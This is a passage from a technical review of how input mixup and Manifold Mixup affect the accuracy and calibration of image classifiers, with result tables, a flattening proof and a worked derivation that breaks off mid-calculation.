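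The test also does not show that soft labels would be enough without blended images. Label smoothing is the closest comparison, and the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that it acts differently from mixup. Mixup at α = 0.4 softens the labels more on average than label smoothing with ε = 0.1, yet its total ECE was only 1.9%, while label smoothing produced at least 4.4 points of underconfidence. This is probably because mixup, unlike label smoothing, leaves the label almost one-hot when the image is almost unblended, so a network that can recognise blends can lower its confidence mainly on them.

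### Training for 1,000 passes

Networks trained without mixup tend to become more overconfident the longer they train, so mixup might only delay the problem. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by extending training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to 1,000 epochs. Without mixup, training loss fell to zero early and training accuracy approached 100%, but with mixup the loss stayed well above zero to the end and ECE showed no upward trend.

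They credit the constant supply of new blends, which prevents memorisation. The soft labels must also contribute, because ever-larger logits raise the loss when the labels are soft. The long runs don't separate these two influences.

### Later measurements with other training recipes

Two more recent sets of experiments give a less favourable picture. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from scratch on three collections. One was ImageNet-200, which contains the same 200 classes as Tiny-ImageNet but at full resolution. All networks, including those without mixup, also trained on randomly cropped, mirrored and distorted images. The table sorts the results by the ECE without mixup:

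| Network and dataset | Accuracy without mixup | Accuracy with mixup | ECE without mixup | ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 83.2% | 83.4% | 4.1% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-200 | 86.8% | 87.7% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 79.1% | 5.6% | 11.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 79.8% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.4% | 60.2% | 15.5% | 6.0% |
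| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 50.1% | 54.1% | 18.3% | 16.6% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases. ECE fell in the three where it had been highest and rose in the three where it had been lowest, as one would expect if mixup lowers confidence whether or not the network was overconfident. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, an accuracy of 87.7% allows at most 12.3 points of overconfidence, so at least 5 of the 17.6 points of ECE must be underconfidence. The other rows don't show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident after mixup. Nauen and colleagues give one value per setting, so the smaller changes, such as the 1.7 points in the last row, may be noise, but a rise from 4% to 15% or more on two networks is unlikely to be.

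Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, varied α on PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet of a slightly different design. At α = 0.2, mixup lowered ECE from 3.3% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.1% to 3.5% on CIFAR-100. At α = 0.4, ECE rose to 11.4% on CIFAR-10 and 12.6% on CIFAR-100, and at α = 1 it reached 14.7% and 15.0%. Accuracy barely changed, staying between 95.6% and 95.8% on CIFAR-10 for every α they tried.

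The two studies' results differ sharply for α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10, where Thulasidasan and colleagues found an ECE of 1.9%. Both trained similar networks for 200 passes, but Thulasidasan and colleagues halved the learning rate (the size of the training steps) three times and picked the best pass, while Hu and colleagues reduced it smoothly almost to zero. Neither study tested whether these training differences explain the gap in results. A value of α that gives good calibration under one training procedure may therefore fail under another.

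Hu and colleagues use the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the images, for all their runs. However, they trained one configuration, α = 1 on CIFAR-10, twice on different hardware and got ECEs of 14.0% and 14.7%. Two runs are too few to estimate noise well, but the 0.7-point gap is another reason to distrust improvements of half a point.

### Mixup in knowledge distillation

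*Knowledge distillation* trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) combined it with mixup. Their student was a version of MobileNetV2, a compact network that also uses skip connections. The teachers had been trained without blended images. During distillation, both networks received the same blends, with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the student learned to match the teacher's output.

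On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the student trained on mixup's blended images, but its loss used the teacher's predictions instead of any labels. The soft target for a 70:30 blend of cat and dog was therefore whatever the teacher predicted for that image, which could be far from 70:30.

The fairest comparison is between students that had the same teacher and the same distillation settings, with and without mixup. On CIFAR-100 the results were:

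| Teacher | Accuracy, without → with mixup | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.8% → 86.3% | 86.4% → 87.5% | 4.0% → 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8% → 85.8% | 87.4% → 88.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.0% → 84.1% | 88.0% → 88.9% | 6.1% → 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.6% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.5% | 3.1% → 3.6% |

Mixup raised the student's average confidence in every row. Calibration improved with the first three teachers because accuracy rose more than confidence. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, an underconfident teacher, the student was underconfident too, and mixup did not help. The gains in accuracy are well above the sampling error of 0.4 points. The changes in ECE are only 0.5 to 2 points, and there were no repeated runs, so the smaller changes could be noise.

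Distillation usually divides the teacher's and student's logits by a temperature before comparing them in the loss. With both weaker teachers, raising this temperature from 2 to 10 lowered the student's confidence. This reduced ECE from 5.0% to 3.7% with ResNet-152, because the student had been overconfident, but increased it from 3.6% to 6.7% with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

Medina and colleagues also state that distillation with mixup reduces overconfidence by an order of magnitude compared with a student trained without a teacher. That comparison adds both a teacher and mixup, and some of its figures are impossible. On CIFAR-10, the student without a teacher has an accuracy of 96.35% and an average confidence of 98.63%, so its ECE can be at most 5.0%, but they report 10.7%. On CIFAR-100, they report an ECE of 4.8% for mixup without a teacher, but average confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points, and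 ECE cannot be smaller than that difference. The paired comparison in the table is therefore more reliable evidence.

### Mixup in a network with several exits

A *multi-exit network* has classifiers at several depths and stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold, so easy images need little computation. But if an early exit is overconfident, the network stops too soon and gives a wrong answer that a later exit might have corrected.

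de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues (2026), in *ADC-RANet*, added mixup to RANet, a network with eight exits that starts with a small version of the image and moves to higher resolutions if necessary. It is not a ResNet, as its blocks place old and new features side by side instead of adding them. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with α = 2, a strong setting, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. When every exit classified all test images, mixup raised accuracy at the first exit from 67.4% to 68.4% and at the last from 74.3% to 76.3%. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points or less, so these gains are larger than the noise.

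In place of ECE, they report the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident exit. These values seem to cover only the images that stop at each exit. At the last exit the reported gap without mixup is 40 points, but an exit that is right on 74% of all test images could be overconfident by at most 26 points across them. With a threshold of 80% confidence, three of the exits compare as follows:

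| Exit | Share of images that stop, without → with mixup | Accuracy on those images | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% → 41% | 88% → 95% | +7 → +1 points |
| 4 | 4% → 4% | 47% → 72% | +46 → +22 points |
| 8 | 5% → 25% | 27% → 42% | +40 → +11 points |

Temperature scaling helped much less, leaving gaps of 7, 39 and 28 points at these exits. The drop in overconfidence with mixup is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most 8 points at any exit. But part of the drop occurs because the first exit now passes many images it used to classify to the later exits, and these images are easier than the few it passed on before.

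The extra caution also requires more computation. Combined across exits, de Araujo and colleagues' figures imply that overall accuracy at this threshold rose from about 73.7% to 76.5%, while average work per image rose from about 32 to 48 million operations. An ordinary RANet with a higher threshold would also stop later and make fewer early mistakes, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation rather than better confidence estimates.

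## Blending hidden features

Input mixup averages pixels, so blending images of a cat and a dog produces a double exposure that doesn't look like a real photograph. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) proposed instead blending hidden features, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Deeper layers respond more to shapes and parts than to single pixels, so an average of their features may represent something closer to a plausible image.

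An artificial task, telling a computer-drawn 1 from a 7, illustrates the possible gain. Every training digit leaned at least 50 degrees to one side, while the test digits stood within 30 degrees of upright. Ordinary training reached 63% accuracy with an NLL of 4.29. Input mixup improved the NLL to 1.42 but the accuracy only to 66%. Blending the settings that produce each digit, such as its angle, and drawing new digits from the blended settings gave 99% accuracy and an NLL of 0.13. Photographs don't come with such settings, so blending hidden features can only approximate this ideal case.

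### The algorithm

Write $g_k$ for the part of the network up to layer $k$ and $f_k$ for the rest, so that the whole network is $f(x) = f_k(g_k(x))$. Manifold Mixup repeats five steps:

1. Draw a mixing layer $k$ at random from the set $S$ of eligible layers.
2. Run two batches of images, $x$ and $x'$, through the network as far as layer $k$.
3. Draw $\lambda$ from Beta(α, α) and blend the features and the one-hot labels in the same proportion, which gives $\tilde{h} = \lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g_k(x')$ and $\tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,y'$.
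4. Run the blended features through the remaining layers to get class probabilities.
5. Compute the loss against the soft label and update the weights of all layers, including those before the mixing layer.

Over many steps, this minimises

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,(x',y')}\;\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{k\sim S}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(\tilde{y},\, f_k(\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g_k(x'))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

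Layer 0 is the input, so $S = \{0\}$ gives input mixup. As with input mixup, the second batch is a shuffled copy of the first, and the whole batch shares one $k$ and one $\lambda$. Drawing $k$ and $\lambda$ separately for each image worked no better.

The eligible layers in Verma and colleagues' 18- and 34-layer ResNets were the input and the outputs of the first two stages, so a third of the training steps were plain input mixup. The soft labels don't depend on the mixing layer. If the two methods produce different confidence at the same α, the difference must come from how the network fits these labels.

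Hidden blending differs from image blending mainly because it happens after some of the network's layers. Training can adjust these layers so that blends of their features become easier to classify, which it cannot do with fixed pixels. When Verma and colleagues blocked the updates to these earlier layers, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

### Why each class flattens

A point can lie on several lines between training images and get a different soft label from each. It might be halfway between one cat and one dog, yet 95% of the way from another cat to another dog. The network can output only one set of probabilities at that point, so at best its output is a compromise between the labels. Input mixup can't remove this conflict, but when hidden features are blended instead, the earlier layers can move them apart until the conflict goes away.

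Verma and colleagues prove that all such conflicts can disappear if the mixing layer has at least $K-1$ features, where $K$ is the number of classes. The training images can then be arranged in feature space so that the loss on every blend is zero, and the rest of the network can be a linear function.

The proof constructs this arrangement. Put all images of class $c$ at a single point $h_c$, and look for a linear function $A^{\top}h + b$ that turns each of these points into the one-hot label of its class. With the points as the columns of a matrix $H$, this requires

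$$A^{\top}H + b\,\mathbf{1}^{\top} = I_K$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $I_K$ is the identity matrix, whose columns are the one-hot labels. The identity matrix has $K$ independent columns. The term $b\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ repeats one column $K$ times, so it can account for only one of them, and $A^{\top}H$ has to supply the other $K-1$. That is possible only with at least $K-1$ features. Since the function is linear, it also turns a 70:30 blend of two points into a 70:30 blend of their labels, which is exactly the target.

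Take three classes and two features. Put the cats at $(1,0)$, the dogs at $(0,1)$ and the trucks at $(0,0)$, and let the rest of the network compute

$$f(h_1, h_2) = (h_1,\; h_2,\; 1-h_1-h_2)$$

The three outputs are the probabilities of cat, dog and truck. An unblended cat gets $(1,0,0)$. A 70:30 blend of cat and dog has features $(0.7, 0.3)$ and gets $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$, and a 60:40 blend of cat and truck has features $(0.6, 0)$ and gets $(0.6, 0, 0.4)$. With only one feature, the three classes would all lie on one line, and some blends of the two outer classes would overlap the middle class.

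If one cat were at $(0.8, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, an 80:20 blend of any other cat with a truck would land on the same point with the label "80% cat", while the cat already there is labeled "100% cat". No function of these two features can output both labels, so the loss is zero only if all the cats share one point. With a third feature that $f$ ignores, the cats could differ in that feature without conflict. Each class would then occupy one of three parallel lines.

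With $D$ features and $K$ classes, the images in each class may differ in at most $D-K+1$ directions. Verma and colleagues call this reduction *flattening*. Their formula implies that most directions remain available in larger layers, which contradicts their claim that most become empty. With 512 features and ten classes, for example, a class loses only nine directions and may still vary in 503.

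### Softmax and cross-entropy

The theorem assumes that both parts of the network can represent any function and that training reaches zero loss. It also covers only training images, so it does not guarantee that the hidden features of a new cat image will fall where those of the training cat images do.

With cross-entropy, the loss on a blend can't reach zero, as the earlier cat-and-dog example showed. The linear solution no longer fits either, because softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities. To match the soft label of a two-class blend exactly, the two logits must differ by $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, which is 0.85 for a 70:30 blend, 2.2 for a 90:10 blend and infinite for an unblended image. But if only a linear layer follows the mixing layer, the difference changes linearly with $\lambda$. For example, the earlier two-class linear classifier, with a best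 logit of about 3.5 on its training points, would give a 70:30 blend 80% confidence instead of 70%.

When several layers follow the blend, the features of blended inputs need not lie on a straight line between the two classes' features. *Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined the last-layer features of networks trained with input mixup. With squared-error loss, the features of a blend were close to the weighted average of the two classes' features, as in the linear solution. With cross-entropy, blends of two images from the same class gathered near that class's position. Blends of different classes formed narrow channels along the boundary between the classes, more densely where $\lambda$ was near one half.

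Fisher and colleagues also followed blended images through the layers of a Vision Transformer trained with input mixup. The features in earlier layers were arranged as if the network had trained with Manifold Mixup. They show this for only two pairs of images, but the result suggests that the two methods may have some of the same effects.

### Low confidence between the classes

In the three-class example, the blends of cats, dogs and trucks lie on the sides of a triangle, and the linear function also assigns probabilities to the points inside. Confidence exceeds 90% only in the three corners, which together make up 3% of the triangle's area. At the centre, each class has a probability of one third.

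Ordinary training includes no examples between the classes, so it doesn't teach a network to be less confident there. Verma and colleagues show this on a small two-dimensional dataset of spirals, using a network with two features in a middle layer. After ordinary training, the network was highly confident almost everywhere, even at points far from any training example. Manifold Mixup pulled each class together and left a broad region of low confidence between the classes. Input mixup also produced regions of low confidence but didn't flatten the classes.

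Calibration depends on which test images have hidden features that lie between the classes. Overconfidence decreases if these are mostly images the network misclassifies, but the network becomes underconfident if many correctly classified images lie there too.

Verma and colleagues measured flattening in fully connected networks, which have no filters or skip connections, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network blended features at one fixed layer. They took the features of each class and computed their singular values, which measure how much the features extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions, from the largest extent to the smallest. At the first hidden layer, the results were:

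| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of all others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7 | 78.7 |
| Weight decay | 33.8 | 73.4 |
| Dropout | 28.8 | 77.5 |
| Input mixup | 33.5 | 66.9 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.7 | 41.0 |

All four methods reduced the largest singular value by a third or more. Only Manifold Mixup reduced the others substantially, by 48%, compared with 15% for input mixup. In further tests with a narrow layer of 12 or 30 features, the flattening was weaker when that layer came early in the network. When Verma and colleagues pooled the features of all classes, the singular values did not differ clearly between the methods. The features therefore varied less within each class, but the classes had not moved closer together. These are small networks on an easy task, so the figures don't show how much flattening occurs in a ResNet.

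### Test error and negative log-likelihood

On residual networks, Verma and colleagues measured error and NLL but not ECE. They trained PreActResNet-18 and its 34-layer version for 1,200 passes, with α = 1 for input mixup and α = 2 for Manifold Mixup, and averaged five runs. In each cell, the three values are for ordinary training, input mixup and Manifold Mixup:

| Network and dataset | Test error | NLL |
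|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 4.83% / 3.82% / 2.95% | 0.190 / 0.186 / 0.137 |
| 34 layers, CIFAR-10 | 4.64% / 2.88% / 2.54% | 0.200 / 0.176 / 0.118 |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-100 | 24.0% / 22.1% / 20.3% | 1.189 / 1.055 / 0.912 |
| 34 layers, CIFAR-100 | 23.6% / 20.5% / 18.4% | 1.189 / 1.039 / 0.877 |
| 18 layers, SVHN | 2.89% / 2.76% / 2.27% | 0.136 / 0.212 / 0.122 |
| 34 layers, SVHN | 2.97% / 2.67% / 2.18% | 0.165 / 0.199 / 0.137 |

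Manifold Mixup had the lowest error and NLL in every row. The features also seem to have improved. Verma and colleagues classified each CIFAR-10 test image by the training images with the nearest features in the 18-layer network, ignoring the network's output. The error was 6.1% with features from ordinary training, 5.5% with input mixup and 5.2% with Manifold Mixup.

The contrast in NLL is sharpest on SVHN. In an 18-layer network, input mixup lowered the error by 0.13 percentage points, less than the ordinary network's standard deviation between runs, but raised NLL from 0.136 to 0.212. A network with the same error would have had a lower NLL, 0.187, if it had assigned a constant 97.2% confidence to every prediction and spread the rest evenly over the other nine classes.

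The likely cause is underconfidence. House-number digits are easy to classify, and a correct answer at 85% confidence has an NLL of 0.16, which is higher than the ordinary network's average over all images, including those it gets wrong. Manifold Mixup avoided this even with the softer labels of α = 2, and lowered NLL to 0.122.

Fewer mistakes also improve NLL, so these results are only indirect evidence about calibration. Compared with ordinary training, Manifold Mixup reduced errors by a larger proportion than NLL on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, for example, errors fell by 39% and NLL by 28%. Higher accuracy could explain the whole improvement in NLL in these comparisons. It is a less plausible explanation for the difference between Manifold Mixup and input mixup on SVHN, where Manifold Mixup made 18% fewer errors but had a 42% lower NLL.

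The choice of α may also have favoured Manifold Mixup. Verma and colleagues tried a range of α values for Manifold Mixup on every dataset, but on the CIFAR collections they ran input mixup only at the previously recommended α = 1. This probably made little difference to accuracy, since in a separate test on CIFAR-10, input mixup's accuracy stayed between 96.7% and 96.8% for every α from 0.5 to 2. Its NLL could have been more sensitive, because its calibration depends much more on α than its accuracy does.

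### Direct comparisons of calibration error

Thulasidasan and colleagues compared the ECE of the two methods in an appendix. They trained both for 200 passes with their usual learning-rate schedule, and Manifold Mixup also for 2,000 passes with the settings of Verma and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Network and dataset | Input mixup, 200 passes | Manifold Mixup, 200 passes | Manifold Mixup, 2,000 passes |
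|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.2%, 2.0% | 96.0%, 4.7% | 97.1%, 7.7% |
| PreActResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 96.4%, 4.0% | 96.2%, 4.0% | 97.5%, 0.7% |
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.6%, 4.7% | 74.8%, 22.0% | 79.7%, 6.0% |
| PreActResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 81.2%, 3.0% | 77.4%, 18.7% | 82.3%, 3.0% |

On CIFAR-100, Manifold Mixup did badly after 200 passes, with an ECE of about 20% and lower accuracy than input mixup. After 2,000 passes, it had caught up in accuracy and had a similar ECE. On CIFAR-10, longer training had mixed effects, raising the ECE of the 18-layer network from 4.7% to 7.7% but lowering that of the 34-layer network from 4.0% to 0.7%. Such similar networks should not differ by a factor of eleven, but the table gives only one value per setting, so chance or a misprint could be responsible.

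Thulasidasan and colleagues call the trend inconsistent and consider input mixup the more practical choice for calibration. However, they did not train input mixup for 2,000 passes, so the table does not show which method is better calibrated after long training.

On ImageNet, both kinds of blending improved calibration and accuracy. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, report that ResNet-50 had an ECE of 5.93% without mixup, 1.18% with input mixup and 1.70% with Manifold Mixup. The error rate fell from 24.0% without mixup to 23.0% with input mixup and 23.3% with Manifold Mixup. These results are probably not new evidence, because *Co-Mixup* (2021) lists the same ECE values to one decimal place, and Shen and colleagues took their error rates for the older methods from it. The half-point difference in ECE is too small to rank the two kinds of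 blending, especially as it seems to come from one network each.

Other comparisons on smaller images show much larger errors. *AlignMixup* (2021) covers PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues tested Manifold Mixup and input mixup on that network and on WideResNet-28×2, a ResNet with twice the usual number of filters.

| Source | Network and dataset | ECE without mixup | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup |
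|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Mixup* | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| *Co-Mixup* | PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4.5% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| *AlignMixup* | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | not given | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, α = 0.4 for both | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, α = 0.4 for both | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10.1% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
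| Hu and colleagues, α = 1 and α = 2 | WideResNet-28×2, CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 21.0% | 12.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, α = 1 and α = 2 | WideResNet-28×2, CIFAR-100 | 11.7% | 16.6% | 8.4% |

Manifold Mixup's ECE is clearly lower in four rows, clearly higher in one, and about the same in two. Much of the error in the table is underconfidence. *Co-Mixup* and *AlignMixup* both found that networks trained with either method were underconfident on CIFAR-100. In the fourth row, Manifold Mixup's accuracy of 95.8% allows at most 4.2 points of overconfidence, so at least 9.7 points of its 13.9-point ECE must be underconfidence.

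### Why α and training length confuse the comparison

Hidden blending more often gives higher accuracy and a better NLL than input blending. The evidence does not establish that it also calibrates better, because which method has the lower ECE changes with the dataset, the network and the training settings.

Many of the comparisons use a different α for each method. With ten classes, the average target for the main image's class is 77.5% at α = 1, the usual setting for input mixup on the CIFAR collections, and about 72% at α = 2, the usual setting for Manifold Mixup. The softer labels alone could therefore make models trained with Manifold Mixup look underconfident. When Hu and colleagues raised α from 0.4 to 2 for Manifold Mixup on PreActResNet-18, ECE rose from 13.9% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 8.0% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy hardly changed.

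At these usual settings, input mixup had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18 (14.7% against 17.4%), but Manifold Mixup had lower ECE with WideResNet-28×2. The difference in α can't explain the WideResNet result, because Manifold Mixup had the softer labels there. Comparing the methods at the same α is also inconclusive, because the ranking at α = 0.4 differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a single run for each. The best α may also differ between the methods. Input mixup had its lowest ECE in this study at α = 0.2, but Hu and colleagues did not try Manifold Mixup below 0.4.

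The effect of training length depends on the learning rate. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100 with Manifold Mixup, the 18-layer network reached 74.8% accuracy in the experiments of Thulasidasan and colleagues but about 80% in those of Hu and colleagues, so too few passes can't fully explain the lower figure. Thulasidasan and colleagues ended training at an eighth of the starting learning rate, while Verma and colleagues ended at a hundredth and Hu and colleagues almost at zero. Large steps late in training may have kept the network from fitting the blends at several layers, which would lower both its accuracy and its confidence.

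None of these comparisons varies α and training length together for both methods. A fairer test would choose each method's α by NLL on held-out images, train both until that NLL stops improving, and repeat every run with several seeds.

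## Why the depth of blending matters

Manifold Mixup draws a new mixing layer at every training step, so its results also depend on which layers are eligible. Verma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with PreActResNet-18, which they trained for 2,000 passes. The network has four stages. Layer 0 is the input image, and layers 1, 2 and 3 are the outputs of the first, second and third stages. They measured accuracy but not calibration:

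| Eligible layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.27% | 76.40% |
| {0} (input mixup) | 96.73% | 78.15% |
| {1} | 96.10% | 78.72% |
| {2} | 95.19% | 76.50% |
| {2, 3} | 95.32% | 76.46% |
| {1, 2} | 96.35% | 78.69% |
| {1, 2, 3} | 96.51% | 79.31% |
| {0, 1} | 96.94% | 78.93% |
| {0, 1, 2} | 97.23% | 79.60% |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 96.92% | 80.18% |

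Blending only after the second stage, or only after the second and third, was no better than ordinary training. But including the second stage seems to help when blending can also happen at shallower layers. Adding it to {0, 1} raised accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Adding the third stage as well raised accuracy by another 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

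The table gives one value per set. In the same team's repeated experiments, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 to 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the smaller differences on CIFAR-100 could be chance. The set {2} scored 1.5 points below input mixup on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 below it on CIFAR-100, which is too large a gap to be chance. The CIFAR-10 values for {0} and {0, 1, 2} are identical to those in a separate test at α = 2, so the whole table probably used that setting.

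### One layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues had already tried hidden features in 2017, always blending at one fixed layer. They also used PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with 200 passes and two strengths of weight decay. Their positions line up with the stages in the later experiment:

| Where blending happens | Layers before / after | Zhang: error with weak / strong weight decay | Verma: error |
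|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 / 18 | 4.24% / 4.68% | 3.27% |
| After the first filter layer | 1 / 17 | 4.44% / 4.51% | not tested |
| After stage 1 | 5 / 13 | 4.56% / 4.61% | 3.90% |
| After stage 2 | 9 / 9 | 5.39% / 5.55% | 4.81% |
| After stage 3 | 13 / 5 | 5.95% / 5.43% | not tested alone |
| After stage 4 | 17 / 1 | 5.39% / 5.15% | not tested |
| No blending | | 5.53% / 5.18% | 4.73% |

The two teams used different training lengths and got different error rates, but both found that blending at a single layer works best at the input, a little less well after the first stage, and hardly at all from the second stage on.

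### Fewer layers see the blends

One likely reason is that only the layers after the blend process blended features. If blending happens after the second stage, the first nine layers receive the same unblended training images in every pass, apart from crops and mirroring, so they can fit the peculiarities of those images much as they would in ordinary training.

The weight-decay columns support this explanation, since a network that mixup already restrains should need less weight decay. With input mixup, the weaker setting lowered the error by 0.44 points compared with the stronger one. The stronger setting was better by 0.35 points without blending, by 0.52 points with blending after stage 3, and by 0.24 points with blending after stage 4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper blending restrains the network less.

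Training loss shows a similar trend. When Verma and colleagues compared networks that blended at different depths, the deepest layer gave the lowest loss. They see this as an advantage because input mixup can cause underfitting. The low loss could equally mean that deep blends are too easy to teach the network much, and the poor accuracy of {2} and {2, 3} supports this reading. Adding deep layers to shallow ones does help, though, which suggests that both readings are partly right and that easy blends may be useful alongside hard ones but work poorly in their place.

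### What the layers before the blend learn

The layers before the blend learn from blended features without ever processing them, because the training signal passes back through the mixing layer. To test how much this matters, Verma and colleagues stopped the signal at the mixing layer, so each step updated only the layers after it. On CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 then had an error of 4.33%, worse than with input mixup. The main experiments had given 4.83% for ordinary training and 2.95% for full Manifold Mixup, so blocking the signal removed about three quarters of the improvement.

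The test also reduced how much the early layers trained, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. With the input and the first two stages eligible for blending, the first stage learned only in the third of steps that blended images, and the second stage in two thirds of steps. If the test ran for 1,200 passes like the main experiments, the first stage still had the equivalent of 400 full passes, so reduced training probably isn't the main cause. The blocked network also had the highest training loss of all the variants, higher even than input mixup. This suggests that the early layers normally rearrange their features so that the later layers can classify the blends.

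Verma and colleagues point out that an early layer cannot yet separate the classes perfectly, which would explain why the flattening of class representations was weaker there. A mixing layer near the input can therefore do little to arrange the classes, while one near the output leaves few layers to train on the blends. Drawing the layer at random from several depths avoids settling for either drawback.

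### Deep features and meaning

Hidden blending was meant to produce more meaningful averages than pixel blending. The synthetic digits test the ideal case of blending the settings that produced each image. The network had to tell a 1 from a 7 and, in two other tasks, which way a digit leaned. Training digits leaned 50 to 70 degrees to the left or 50 to 80 degrees to the right.

| Test digits | Training | Accuracy | NLL |
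|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30° left or 10–30° right | Ordinary | 1.6% | 8.83 |
| | Input mixup | 0.0% | 6.06 |
| | Blended angles | 94.8% | 0.49 |
| 20–30° left, or from 10° left to 30° right | Ordinary | 21.3% | 7.00 |
| | Input mixup | 18.4% | 4.31 |
| | Blended angles | 84.0% | 0.46 |

In the second task, the labels count everything from 10 degrees left to 30 degrees right as "right".

Input mixup lowered NLL in both tasks but did not improve accuracy. An NLL of 6.06 still corresponds to a probability of about 0.2% for the true class, so in the first task the network was typically 99.8% confident in a wrong answer. A blend of two strongly tilted digits looks nothing like an upright digit, and its soft label did little to reduce the network's confidence on upright digits.

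Blending the angles worked far better, but even an ideal feature space gives the right soft labels only if the boundary between two classes lies about halfway between them. The midpoint between the average left-leaning and right-leaning training digit is 2.5 degrees to the right, so an even blend teaches the network to put the class boundary there. In the second task, the true boundary lies between 10 and 20 degrees to the left. A boundary at 2.5 degrees to the right would misclassify 16% of the test digits, which matches the measured accuracy of 84%.

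Verma and colleagues present these tasks as an illustration and make no claim about when real networks learn such clean features. Not every method benefits from blending hidden features. AdaMix, which Hongyu Guo, Mao and Zhang proposed in 2018, learns to choose blends that don't overlap with real examples of other classes. According to Verma and colleagues, its developers reported that it performed much worse on hidden features, so they used it only on images. AdaMix may work for different reasons than Manifold Mixup, since it is designed to avoid conflicting labels, while Manifold Mixup relies on the network to move its features until the conflicts disappear.

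Later experiments showed that deep blending can work very well. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) introduced MultiMix, which combines the features of all 128 images in a batch and creates 1,000 blends per training step. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose as blending moved deeper and was highest when it took place just before the final linear layer. MultiMix reached 81.8%, compared with 80.0% for Manifold Mixup and 76.7% without blending.

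This can be reconciled with the failure of {2} and {2, 3} because MultiMix used ordinary input mixup in about half of its training steps, so every layer still learned to process blended images. *AlignMixup* compared sets of layers for plain blending on CIFAR-100, and the most accurate combination was the input and a vector of 512 features near the output. Together with the good result for {0, 1, 2, 3}, these findings suggest that deep blending improves accuracy mainly when the network also trains on blended images.

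### When only a linear layer follows

The effect of depth on confidence is easiest to calculate when only a linear layer follows the blend. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result.

Take two classes and a single logit $f$, so that the first class has probability $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. Suppose that unblended images of the first class have logit $+m$ and those of the second class $-m$. Since the last layer is linear, a blend with share $\lambda$ of the first class has the logit

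$$\lambda m - (1-\lambda)\,m = (2\lambda - 1)\,m$$

The layers before the blend can choose $m$, but once they have, they cannot change where any blend of the two classes lands. With $\lambda$ uniform between 0 and 1 (α = 1), the average loss on pairs of different classes is

$$L(m) = \int_0^1 \Bigl[-\lambda \log \sigma\bigl((2\lambda-1)m\bigr) - (1-\lambda)\log \sigma\bigl(-(2\lambda-1)m\bigr)\Bigr]\,d\lambda$$

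To find the best $m$, set the slope of $L$ to zero and substitute $u = 2\lambda - 1$, which gives

$$\int_0^1 u \tanh\!\left(\frac{um}{2}\right) du = \frac13$$

Numerically, the integral is 0.3334 at $m = 2.60$, so 2.60 is the solution to two decimal places. An unblended image then gets a confidence of $\sigma(2.60) = 0.931$.

With two equally common classes, half of all random pairs come from the same class. Their blends land at $+m$ or $-m$ with a one-hot label, which pushes $m$ up. The condition becomes

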